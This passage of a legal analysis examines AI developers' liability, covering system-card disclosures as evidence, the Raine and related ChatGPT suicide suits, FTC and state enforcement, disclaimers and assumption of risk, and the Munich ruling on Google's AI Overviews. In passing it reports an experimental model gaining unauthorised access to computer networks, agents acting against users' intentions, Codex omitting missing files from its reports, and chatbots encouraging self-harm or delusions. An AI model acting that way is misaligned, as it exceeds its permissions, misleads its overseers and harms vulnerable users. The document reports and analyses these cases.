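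The date at which the test applies is a more serious difficulty for AI. Goodrich sold Martinez's tyre once, but a chatbot's developer supplies its product every day and can change it overnight. The AI LEAD Act refers to "the time of sale or distribution" but does not specify whether that means the day the user signed up or the day of the harmful conversation. The European directive is clearer: if the manufacturer keeps control of a product, courts consider the moment when it left that control. A chatbot running on the developer's own computers has not left it. A developer in Europe will therefore struggle to defend a design as the best available at launch if a better one became practical before the injury.

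## The case that disclosure should count against the developer

A claimant who argues that a developer should have built a safer system usually has to show what the developer knew and when. The easiest evidence to obtain is often something the developer itself published. Some claimants' lawyers and state officials therefore treat a disclosed failure mode as evidence against the developer. In their view, a company that described a danger and released the system anyway has less excuse than one that did not know about it.

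### How a published page becomes proof

American courts generally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it says, but they let a claimant use the defendant's own statements. The patient in the clinic example could show the jury OpenAI's system card without calling the engineers who wrote it. The card would establish a date by which OpenAI knew of the omissions, and it would make the injury look foreseeable, since people act on reports that seem complete. OpenAI's statement that extra instructions in Codex reduce the omissions would also help the patient prove that the problem had a remedy.

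Evidence that a company knew of a danger and had a feasible remedy can support punitive damages, which a jury adds to compensation as punishment. California allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes despicable conduct in "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's safety. A company is liable for punitive damages only if a senior manager took part in the misconduct or approved it.

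The classic case is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). Ford's own crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank was vulnerable in rear-end collisions, and better protection would have cost a few dollars per car. A California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge had cut from $125 million, because the jury could find that Ford's management knew this and decided to save the money. The case for punitive damages would have been much weaker if no affordable remedy had existed. A developer that publishes a failure and leaves an inexpensive fix undone is therefore in more danger of punitive damages than one that publishes a failure nobody can yet fix.

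### The Raine complaint

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* cites two of OpenAI's publications as evidence of what the company knew.

The first is OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published on 7 August 2025, which also gives scores for GPT-4o, the model Adam used. GPT-4o scored 100 percent on handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked a single question, but 73.5 percent when they held a conversation of several turns. Adam's parents argue that OpenAI designed the model for long conversations but had tested its safety almost entirely with isolated questions, which produced misleadingly perfect scores.

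The second is a blog post, *Helping people when they need it most*. OpenAI published it on the day the family sued, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* notes. The post acknowledged that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly mention a suicide hotline at first and, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have blocked. The complaint presents this as an admission that OpenAI had known about the weakness and kept the product on the market.

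The dates weaken both documents as evidence of what OpenAI knew before Adam died. OpenAI published them about four months after his death, and a score in an August report does not prove that anyone at the company had that score in April. OpenAI did write that it had "learned over time" about the problem, which suggests earlier knowledge, but the family will need internal records to establish when. The charge of concealment is also harder to support for the period after 7 August, because OpenAI published the lower score that day, 19 days before the lawsuit. The card is better evidence that GPT-4o was defective and that a more realistic test was possible.

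The blog post could be more useful to a later claimant. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, eight months after the post appeared. His family can argue that OpenAI had already described the danger in public. They would still have to show that the model he used had the same weakness and that his conversations were the kind the post describes.

No court appears to have decided how much these publications prove. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that 33 suits, including the Habib family's, were proceeding together before Judge Ethan Schulman as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI was arguing that ChatGPT is a service. If the court agreed, the strict liability claims would fail before anyone weighed the evidence of what the company knew. KQED's *Families Suing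 OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, also published on 1 December, likewise treats OpenAI's legal responsibility as an open question. The closest ruling is still Judge Conway's in *Garcia*, which accepted that internal reports could support an inference that Google knew of a defect.

### Knowing a tendency and knowing a danger

A system card reports how often a model fails across many tests, but it cannot identify a particular user at risk. The Raine family alleges that OpenAI also had information that Adam was at risk. According to the complaint, OpenAI's automated moderation flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, and ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that he was 16. The same moderation system gave the last photograph he uploaded a self-harm score of zero.

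Knowledge of a general tendency is usually enough for claims of negligent design, defective design or failure to warn, because a developer makes design and warning decisions for all its users at once. A claim that the developer should have stepped in to protect a particular person normally needs more specific knowledge, as does a defamation claim that requires actual malice. In *Walters*, Judge Cason would not infer from OpenAI's general disclaimers that the company knew one particular statement was false.

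Lawsuits over two shootings depend on the difference between knowing about a general failure mode and knowing about a particular attacker. Families from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven suits in April 2026 over a school shooting that February. They claim that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and failed to tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A system card admitting that ChatGPT sometimes helps people plan violence would strengthen a design claim in either case, but it would not prove that OpenAI knew about either attacker.

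If software flagged a user but no employee saw the score, OpenAI could say that nobody at the company knew about it. The families could reply that a company that builds a detector to find dangerous users should act on what it detects. That reply seems right when a high score recurs for weeks, but much less so for a single doubtful score, because a service with hundreds of millions of users will produce a great many of those every day.

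### Disclaimers that contradict the advertising

Consumer protection officials can use a disclosure against a company without proving that anyone was injured. They compare what the company admits in its terms with what it promises in its advertising.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that matters to their choices. In the same statement, the FTC warns that fine print may not correct a misleading headline, because many people read only the headline. The FTC's 2013 guidance on digital advertising, *.com Disclosures*, adds that a disclosure can qualify a claim but "cannot cure a false claim".

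The FTC has applied this to several AI companies. DoNotPay had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its output matched a human lawyer's work, and agreed to pay $193,000 in a settlement that became final in February 2025. Later that year the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate, though it was right only 53 percent of the time in independent tests on general text. Under its current leadership, the FTC has been less willing to punish a company for what customers might do with a tool. In December 2025 it withdrew an order against Rytr, whose software could write fake reviews.

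A precise figure is easier to challenge in court than a slogan. Courts treat vague boasts as puffery, which reasonable people do not take literally, so OpenAI could defend "A new standard for professional work" more easily than Workado could defend its 98 percent figure. In September 2024 Texas settled a dispute over one such figure with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarised patients' records for hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.001 percent, or fewer than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, used this claim as evidence against the company, alleging that the rate was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it agreed to explain how it calculated such figures and to tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products.

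In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, about chatbots that flatter users or encourage their delusions. The attorneys general asked for conspicuous warnings, but also for safety tests before release, recall procedures, and outside audits that the auditors could publish without the company's approval. They also wanted companies to notify users exposed to harmful output, much as companies do after a data breach. The letter has no legal force of its own, but it makes it harder for any of the 13 to claim later that nobody had told them about the problem.

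Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) describes advertisements in which ChatGPT helps to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a team of PhD-level experts in your pocket. It objects that these advertisements "do not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong". It also alleges that consumers cannot avoid the dangers because OpenAI makes no effort to tell the public about them. That allegation goes too far, because OpenAI includes a short line about mistakes under the chat box and warnings in its terms. A stronger version of Florida's argument is that a farmer who has seen the advertisement may not take that line very seriously.

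Eight more states sued on 14 October. Their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. The states cite OpenAI's own admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that AI agents can act against their users' intentions. Fifteen state attorneys general (2026), six of them from states that later sued, had already written to Altman on 3 August about an experimental OpenAI model that gained unauthorised access to several computer networks. In Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson points to parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users. The suits are in eight separate state courts and were less than two months old at the start of December,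 so no judge has yet ruled on the argument from OpenAI's admissions.

### If candour is punished

The Raine complaint also supplies the best argument against using disclosures this way. OpenAI replaced an unrealistic test with a better one, applied it to an older model as well as the new one, and published a score that made the older model look bad. If it had kept the old test, it could have continued to report 100 percent. A company lawyer who reads the complaint may conclude that adopting the better test was a mistake.

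To reduce the risk, such a lawyer can have the company skip the tests most likely to find something, describe the results too vaguely to prove anything, or keep them inside the company. Vague wording may be the most tempting option. A claimant who has to prove that the company knew of a particular danger can do little with "output may not always be accurate" but a lot with "the model omits missing files from its reports." The law would then reward the less informative sentence. Programmers would lose a warning they could act on, and rival developers would not learn which failure to look for. People hurt as a result would probably never find out that a missing test played a part.

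In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School compares liability rules by whether they give a company good reason to investigate risks. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm whether or not it investigated, so it gains from finding out which precautions are worth their cost. Under negligence, a company can lower the standard it has to meet by not investigating if courts judge it only by what it knew. It loses that advantage when courts also consider whether it should have investigated.

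In *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky of Stanford extended the analysis to the publication of test results. They found that a duty to publish makes companies share more of what they know but can discourage them from learning about risks in the first place. As a simplified example, suppose a safety test costs $1 million and is equally likely to produce good news, which would add $3 million to profits if published, or bad news, which would subtract $3 million. If the company may hide bad news and buyers don't treat silence as a bad sign, the test brings in $1.5 million on average, for an expected gain of $500,000 after its cost. If the company must publish either result, the possible gain and loss cancel out, and it expects to lose the $1 million it spent on the test.

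Polinsky and Shavell found the same tension under negligence, but not under strict liability. Under strict liability, buyers can expect compensation if the product hurts them, so information about its risks doesn't change what they will pay, and the company has no commercial reason to hide it. This assumes that victims can collect whether or not the company discloses the risks. If victims need the disclosure to win a lawsuit, as they might in AI cases, the company has a reason to withhold it even under strict liability.

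Most of the direct evidence comes from other fields. In *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (2009), Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk studied 827 American class actions over companies' disclosures to investors. Companies responded by disclosing less, and the information they did disclose was no better. That supports the objection, although shareholders' suits often concern a forecast that proved wrong, and a company can stop making forecasts more easily than it can stop testing a product that might kill someone.

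A study of hospitals points the other way. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about its medical errors and offering compensation where it was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues, in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (2010), found that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. The study had no comparison group, and claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan for part of the period, so the programme may not explain the whole decline. Michigan also paid patients, so a developer that publishes a failure and then fights every claim should not expect the same result.

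OpenAI's conduct is slight evidence against a severe chilling effect on disclosure. In November 2026, a month after eight states cited its admissions in court, it still listed its new models' omissions among the highlights at the front of a system card. But nobody outside the company can tell what it chose not to test or left out of the card.

### Silence is also a risk

A developer that publishes nothing is still liable for dangers it should have discovered. Under the official comments to the Third Restatement, a seller is treated as knowing what reasonable testing would have revealed. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they had a duty to test their products.

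A developer that says nothing also has no warning to point to if it is sued. Mathias Habib's father told the San Francisco Focal, "If my son knew that there was a risk, he wouldn't have touched it." A claimant in a failure-to-warn case has to prove something close to that, and without a warning the developer has little to rebut it with.

Keeping results inside the company offers limited protection too, because claimants can demand internal documents before trial. In *USA Trends and Developments*, Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), lawyers at a firm that defends companies, describe a hypothetical case over bad advice from an AI tool in which the claimant's side obtains product tests, internal debates about the design and early drafts of the safety language. They expect disclaimers to "fade into the background" by the time of the trial. A draft warning that the company weakened before release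 would probably do it more damage than a frank warning that it published.

Test records can also help a developer. Lena Kempe, a lawyer who advises technology companies, calls them "a crucial defense" in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026). She also recommends disclosing foreseeable risks to consumers. In *Walters*, OpenAI won on the issue of fault partly because it could show what it had done to reduce hallucinations.

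These replies work better for failures that any competent test would find than for subtle ones. To show what a reasonable test would have revealed, a claimant may have to pay experts to run it, perhaps on a model the developer has since withdrawn. Wendy Wagner made a similar point about chemicals in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), arguing that when victims must prove harm with scientific evidence that only the manufacturer is well placed to produce, the manufacturer benefits from not producing it. An unusual failure that appears only after hundreds of messages could stay hidden in the same way.

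### What developers must disclose anyway

Legislatures can reduce the problem by making some disclosures compulsory, so that a company's lawyer cannot advise silence about them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses and restrictions. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their assessments of those risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith.

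New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places similar duties on the largest developers but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. In both states a violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and in New York the maximum rises for repeated violations. Only the state can enforce either law, so someone injured by a model cannot sue under them, though a published report may still serve as evidence in an ordinary claim.

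California's threshold for a catastrophic risk matches the one in Illinois's SB 315: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Most failures that have led to lawsuits fall far below that threshold.

| Failure | Must the developer disclose it under SB 53? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot invents a court case, and a judge fines the lawyer who cited it. | No. |
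| Codex omits a missing file from its report, and one patient ends up in intensive care. | Probably not, unless the state regards the omission as a loss of control over the model. |
| Someone steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and a person is injured as a result. | Yes, in an incident report, even though only one person is hurt. |
| A large developer's assessment finds that its new model could help someone build a biological weapon. | Yes, in a summary published when it releases the model. |

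So the law does not require OpenAI to publish the page the clinic's patient would rely on, or to report a hallucination rate or a score for long conversations about suicide. For those ordinary failures, the worry that developers will become less candid still largely applies.

California's SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to publish how they prevent content that encourages suicide and, from July 2027, to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Legislators could write similar rules for medical tools or coding agents, with a standard test for each so that a company could not choose an easy one.

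### Protecting candour without excusing the harm

The law already protects some safety information without rewarding it with immunity. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence stops claimants from using a company's later repairs to prove negligence, a defect, or the need for a warning. One reason for the rule is that a later repair proves little about earlier fault. An English judge remarked in 1869 that it would be wrong to hold that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". The other reason is that companies might delay repairs if juries could treat them as confessions.

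Suppose OpenAI responds to the patient's injury by adding the file check that the patient would propose as a safer design. In federal court, Rule 407 would bar the patient from using that change as evidence against the old design. The patient could still support the original claim with the system card, which would be admissible because OpenAI published it before the injury, and with the evidence about Codex's earlier instructions.

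Several federal courts, including an appeals court in *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), have held that the rule against using later repairs to prove fault covers the repair but not the company's analysis of what went wrong. On that reading, the rule would not cover OpenAI's August 2025 acknowledgement that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, but it would cover the new safeguards the company introduced afterwards.

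California's courts give developers even less protection. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's supreme court held that California's version of the rule does not apply to strict liability claims, because a mass producer would hardly forgo a repair and risk many more lawsuits just to keep that repair out of evidence. The difference could affect two suits over the same events. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after long conversations with ChatGPT. Her death is the subject of a state case, and his is the subject of a federal one. The Daily Journal (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt the federal case in favour of the state case. Both include strict liability claims, so the state jury might hear about OpenAI's later safeguards as evidence of a defect when the federal jury could not.

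Aviation regulators protect people who report mistakes before anyone is hurt. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and others have been able to report errors to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns, and the FAA does not use the reports to punish the people who sent them. A pilot who reports within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension for an unintentional violation, though the FAA may still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and it doesn't stop an injured passenger from suing the airline.

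In medicine, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets a hospital or clinic send an analysis of an error to an approved patient safety organisation, and the patient's lawyer generally cannot obtain that analysis or use it in court. The Act does not protect the medical record or other records that the provider keeps separately. The clinic could therefore send a frank account of how the allergy disappeared from its software, and the patient could still sue using the chart, the nurse's testimony and the software's logs.

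An equivalent for AI could let OpenAI send a confidential analysis of the same event to an independent body, which would warn other developers that coding agents omit missing files. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from requests under California's public records law, but it does not make the facts in them secret from a court. A wider system would need the same limit. If a developer could make its test results, logs and old models confidential by attaching them to a report, the patient would lose the evidence needed to prove the claim, and the developer would in practice be immune. The protection should cover only the analysis the developer writes for the independent body, and the patient should still be able to obtain everything the developer would have kept anyway.

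## Whether the person harmed accepted the risk

If a claimant proves that a developer knew of a failure, the developer may reply that the claimant knew of it too and used the system anyway. This defence rests on the principle of *volenti non fit injuria*, roughly "a willing person suffers no legal wrong". OpenAI has made a version of the argument against the Raine family, citing the clause under which people use ChatGPT at their "sole risk".

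The principle is appealing partly because it respects other people's decisions. Adults ski and ride motorcycles, and the law doesn't usually make somebody else pay when they get hurt. The principle can also lower prices. Suppose a coding tool causes its average user $15 of harm a year. A developer that has to pay for that harm will raise the price by $15 plus the cost of handling claims, perhaps another $10. A programmer who checks every file gets almost nothing for the extra $25 and might prefer a cheaper tool without the right to sue, but a law that forbids this bargain in effect forces them to buy insurance.

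The bargain is reasonable for that programmer. But it depends on the programmer knowing roughly how large the risk is, and on the harm falling on the programmer rather than a clinic's patient.

### What counts as accepting a risk

In *Murphy v. Steeplechase Amusement Co.* (1929), James Murphy broke his kneecap on the Flopper, a moving belt at Coney Island that made its riders fall over. Other people were falling on it when he got on. New York's highest court overturned his award, and Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that "the timorous may stay at home". Murphy could see the danger, which was the point of the ride, and he could easily have walked past.

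Murphy accepted the risk by his conduct. People can also accept a risk by contract, agreeing in advance not to sue or to limit what they can recover. The difference matters for AI because a contract requires much less knowledge. Acceptance by conduct generally requires that the person actually knew of the danger and understood it, whereas a contract can bind a user who had reasonable notice of the terms and ticked a box, even if the user never read them.

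Few users understand the danger of a chatbot as well as Murphy understood the Flopper. He knew what a fall looked like and that falls were common. A user who reads that output "may not always be accurate" does not learn how often the system fails or how serious the failures are. This is a bigger obstacle to showing consent than the user's inability to tell which answer will be wrong, since Murphy could not tell which lurch of the belt would throw him either. A doctor who reads that a tool misses one dangerous drug interaction in 200 can decide whether to rely on it. A developer that wants to argue consent therefore has a reason to publish failure rates and their consequences.

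A user also does not accept a danger merely by failing to look for it. Under comment n to section 402A of the Second Restatement, a user who fails to discover a defect, or to guard against the possibility of one, keeps a strict liability claim, but loses it by discovering the defect, understanding the danger and unreasonably carrying on. The programmer who passed on Codex's report without checking it was careless but did not know that a file was missing. The case would be different if the programmer had noticed Codex drop a file the week before and still sent the next report to the clinic unread. Even then, many states would now reduce the programmer's damages under comparative fault instead of barring the claim.

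Consent also requires a real choice, though courts were once much less strict about this. In *Lamson v. American Axe & Tool Co.* (1900), a man who painted hatchets had complained that a new drying rack might drop them on him. His employer told him to use it or leave. A hatchet fell on him, and he lost his case. Oliver Wendell Holmes, then chief justice of Massachusetts, wrote, "He stayed, and took the risk." Legislatures later took this defence away from most employers when they introduced workers' compensation. An employee who must use an AI agent to keep a job is in much the same position as the painter, although the defendant would be the agent's developer, which did not order the employee to use it.

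A person's capacity to accept a risk is harder to judge for a chatbot than for a fairground ride, because people use chatbots for months and their condition can change. If the allegations in the Winters complaint are true, Scott could no longer sensibly weigh a warning about medical advice once ChatGPT had persuaded him that doctors were the danger. The product can also change. A programmer who knew how often GPT-6 Astra omitted obstacles and accepted that rate did not thereby accept GPT-6.2 Astra's higher rate.

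### Terms that disclaim liability for injury

Developers rely mostly on contracts because proving what a user understood is difficult. American courts have a long record of refusing to enforce contracts that shift the risk of injury to consumers.

In May 1955 Claus Henningsen bought a new Plymouth for his wife, Helen. Ten days after delivery, she was driving it when something cracked under the hood, the steering wheel spun in her hands and the car hit a wall. Fine print on the back of the purchase order limited the manufacturer's obligation to replacing defective parts for 90 days or 4,000 miles. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to enforce that limit. The big American carmakers all used the same warranty, so a buyer who disliked it had almost no alternative. The court also let Helen Henningsen recover, although she had signed nothing.

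In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), Hugo Tunkl had signed a form releasing a university hospital from liability for its staff's negligence. He signed it on entering the hospital, in great pain and under sedation. California's Supreme Court held the release invalid and listed the features that make such an agreement contrary to the public interest. The business is of a kind that governments regulate, and it offers any member of the public an important service that is often a practical necessity. It has much more bargaining power than the customer, uses a standard form, and has the customer under its control. A release can be invalid without having every one of these features.

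The court also considered whether customers could pay a reasonable extra fee to keep the right to sue for negligence. OpenAI's terms for individuals offer no such option. This bears directly on the argument from price, because if customers do get a discount for giving up a claim, a developer could show it by offering both prices.

A developer could answer that people can do without a chatbot in a way they can't do without a hospital. California courts have often enforced releases for other services people can do without, such as gyms, ski resorts and scuba lessons. But the state's Supreme Court held in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007) that such a release cannot cover gross negligence. Someone who uses a chatbot to write fantasy stories resembles a skier more than a patient, but has accepted the same terms as someone who asks it about chest pain, whose position is closer to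 Tunkl's.

Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales. Section 2-719(3) makes a limit on damages for personal injury from consumer goods "prima facie unconscionable", meaning that a court will treat it as too unfair to enforce unless the seller shows otherwise. The presumption does not apply to limits on damages for commercial loss. The section covers goods, and courts disagree about whether that includes software, especially software used over the internet.

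The Third Restatement has a firmer rule for products. Under section 18, neither a seller's disclaimer nor a buyer's waiver defeats an otherwise valid product liability claim for personal injury caused by a new product. If a chatbot is a product, as Judge Conway held for some claims in *Garcia*, a "sole risk" clause should do little against an injured user in a state that follows this rule. If it is a service, the user has to argue from cases like *Tunkl*. OpenAI's argument in San Francisco that ChatGPT is a service could therefore help it both avoid strict liability and enforce its terms.

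It is still largely uncertain how courts will treat a liability cap in an AI developer's own terms. Judge Cason in Georgia and the court in Hangzhou both gave disclaimers weight as evidence of what readers understood and how careful the developer had been, but neither had to decide whether a contract could limit an injured user's damages. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, warn policymakers against taking AI terms at face value before courts have tested them. They mainly doubt limits on what users may do with models and outputs, because developers probably don't own either under copyright law. A liability cap doesn't depend on ownership, so that criticism may not apply to it.

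In September 2025, a mother testifying as Jane Doe told a US Senate subcommittee that Character Technologies had forced her into arbitration. She said the company argued that terms her son had supposedly accepted at 15 bound him and capped its liability at $100. The company denied offering her $100. Because arbitration is private, disputes like hers may produce no public ruling on whether such a cap is valid.

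### Consumers, businesses and children

The same clause can defeat one customer's claim and have no effect on another's. The table shows the likely result in most US states, assuming the terms were clear and the user had proper notice of them.

| Who claims, and for what | Would the developer's terms limit the claim? |
|---|---|
| An adult consumer, for an injury | Probably not if the system is a product. Less certain if it is a service. |
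| An adult consumer, for lost money | Often, unless the term is unconscionable or a consumer statute forbids it. |
| A hospital group that negotiated its contract, for lost revenue | Almost always, apart from fraud and other serious misconduct. |
| The freelance programmer who clicked "accept", for a lost client | Usually. Courts protect businesses less, even small ones that negotiated nothing. |
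| A 15-year-old, for an injury | Usually not, because a minor can cancel most contracts. |
| The clinic's patient, for an injury | No, because the patient never agreed to them. |

The argument from consent is strongest for the hospital group. It has lawyers, and it can ask for test results, demand a higher liability cap or a lower price, and insure against its own losses. If it accepts a contract that describes Codex's omissions and makes the buyer bear the resulting losses, a court has little reason to rewrite the deal. But the hospital can't waive its patients' claims.

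Developers may try to solve the problem of child users by requiring a parent's permission. New Jersey's Supreme Court considered a similar arrangement in *Hojnowski v. Vans Skate Park* (2006), after a 12-year-old broke his leg at a skateboarding park where his mother had signed a waiver form. The court held that a parent cannot sign away a child's future injury claim against a commercial business but can agree to arbitrate it. Under that rule, a developer might lose the protection of its liability cap but still keep the case in front of a private arbitrator. Some other states do enforce waivers signed by parents.

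In the UK, section 65 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015 bars a business from using a contract term or notice to exclude or restrict its liability to a consumer for death or personal injury caused by negligence. The section also says that a person has not voluntarily accepted a risk merely because they agreed to the term or knew about the notice. This rules out the simplest version of the known-limitation defence, in which a one-line warning under the chat box is enough by itself to prove that the user accepted the risk.

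For other losses, British consumers have rights over quality and fitness that contracts cannot remove, chiefly for digital content they have paid for. Contracts between businesses may exclude liability for such losses if the term is reasonable. EM Law (2026), a London law firm, advises AI suppliers to write specific disclaimers because a court may find that a general one does not cover the failure in question. It adds that a business customer who acknowledges in the contract that some output will be wrong may be unable to sue over wrong output later. The freelance programmer would also count as a business in Britain, but could at least argue that a term was unreasonable for a customer with no power to change it.

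### The Munich publishers

Contract terms cannot bind someone who never agreed to them, but a developer can still argue that the people who read its output knew not to trust it. Google made this argument in Germany in 2026.

Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the name of a Munich publisher. For searches with that combination on 20 and 26 January, Google displayed above the usual links an AI Overview, a summary that a language model composes from search results. The summary began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious practices, such as luring customers into subscriptions they did not know they were buying. It also advised readers on what to do if the publisher demanded money. The system had confused the publisher with other companies. None of the linked sources connected the publisher to those companies, and the first, a law firm's warning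 about someone else, did not mention the publisher.

The publisher and a subsidiary complained through a lawyer on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process a complaint sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they used. On 10 February a search still produced a similar text. On 28 May the Munich Regional Court I (2026) granted most of the injunction they sought, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

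Google's main defence was that it ran a search engine and was only passing on content from other websites. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* explains that German courts hold an ordinary search engine liable only after someone notifies it of a manifest violation. The judges declined to extend that protection to AI Overviews because Google's system had written its own text, and the worst claims in it did not appear in any source.

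At the hearing, Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links to check. The judges accepted that this might be true, but held that a speaker is liable for a false statement even if the audience could have disproved it. They relied on German press law's *Titelseitenleser*, or front-page reader, who sees a headline on a magazine's cover and never opens the magazine. If the headline makes sense alone, the magazine is liable for it, regardless of any explanation in the article inside. The overview also made sense alone, and its text contained no hint of "any unreliability of the content".

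The judges added that Google's argument would "significantly diminish the very utility of the feature". People read an AI Overview to avoid opening ten links, and it would save them no time if they had to open the links anyway. Any developer faces the same difficulty if it advertises a tool as a way to save work and then argues in court that users should have redone the work themselves.

This reasoning is persuasive but incomplete. A rough summary can be useful to someone who checks only the parts that matter, as a shopper might do before accusing a company of fraud. Its usefulness depends on how easy it is to check, and the evidence on that point favours the court. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the start-up Oumi found AI Overviews answered correctly 91 percent of the time, but that the linked sources did not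 support 56 percent of the correct answers. Users who followed the links would therefore often find no support even for a correct answer.

PPC Land, a marketing news site, notes that the judgment is preliminary relief. The court ruled quickly on documents and sworn statements, and ordered Google to stop repeating the claims but not to pay damages. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that Google said it would appeal, and no appeal ruling appears to have followed. Under German procedure, an injunction case can go no higher than the regional appeal court. The Federal Court of Justice may consider the wider question sooner in a separate case from Hamm, which rests on unfair competition law.

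### Why Munich and Georgia disagreed

In *Walters*, OpenAI's warnings to Frederick Riehl helped defeat the claim of Mark Walters, who had never agreed to them. Judge Cason reasoned that, because of the warnings, nobody had defamed Walters. She did not find that he had accepted any risk. Unlike a contract, a warning that works this way can defeat the claim of someone who never saw it.

Much of the difference between the two cases comes from the law. The publishers wanted an order to stop, which does not depend on fault (LG München I, 2026). Walters wanted damages, so he had to prove fault. German law would generally require the publishers to prove fault too if they sued for damages. The courts also allocated the burden of proof differently. For most of the damaging factual claims, the Munich court required Google to show that they were true.

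The facts differed at least as much:

- Riehl had a warning below the text box throughout his chat. Google's overview had an icon that opened a box with further explanations, but the answer itself contained no warning.
- ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link. The first word of Google's answer was "Yes".
- Riehl was the only known reader, and he soon established that the story was false. Anyone who searched for the publisher could have seen Google's text.
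- Walters never asked OpenAI for a correction. The publishers complained twice and still found a similar text a week later.

If the publishers had sued in Georgia, they would still have had to prove negligence, but a company that keeps showing a false accusation after two complaints is in a much weaker position than OpenAI was. Cason's reasoning about what readers believed would also have been harder to apply to an answer without a warning. The publishers' case might well have reached a jury, unless a court held that the federal law protecting websites from liability for other people's content also covers AI summaries.

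If Walters had sued in Munich, he would not have needed to prove fault, which was his largest problem. The warnings would still have weakened his case, because German courts also interpret a statement in the context its readers can see, and Riehl could see several warnings. But a single disclaimer under the chat box might not have been enough to defeat his claim. In September 2025 a Hamburg court had already applied German rules on personal and corporate reputation to a chatbot's invention, as Vetrugno notes. Google could lose without any finding of carelessness because German law did not require one. The Munich judges gave so little weight to what users supposedly knew mostly because of the facts of the case.

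A third ruling supports this reading. Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court rejected a perfume company's trademark claim over AI Overviews that recommended cheaper imitations. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains that the Berlin judges thought a reasonable user would recognise the text as a summary of other websites. Each statement there had a supporting link. The legal question was also different, since the trademark claim depended on whether Google had used the brand names in its own advertising, so both rulings can be right.

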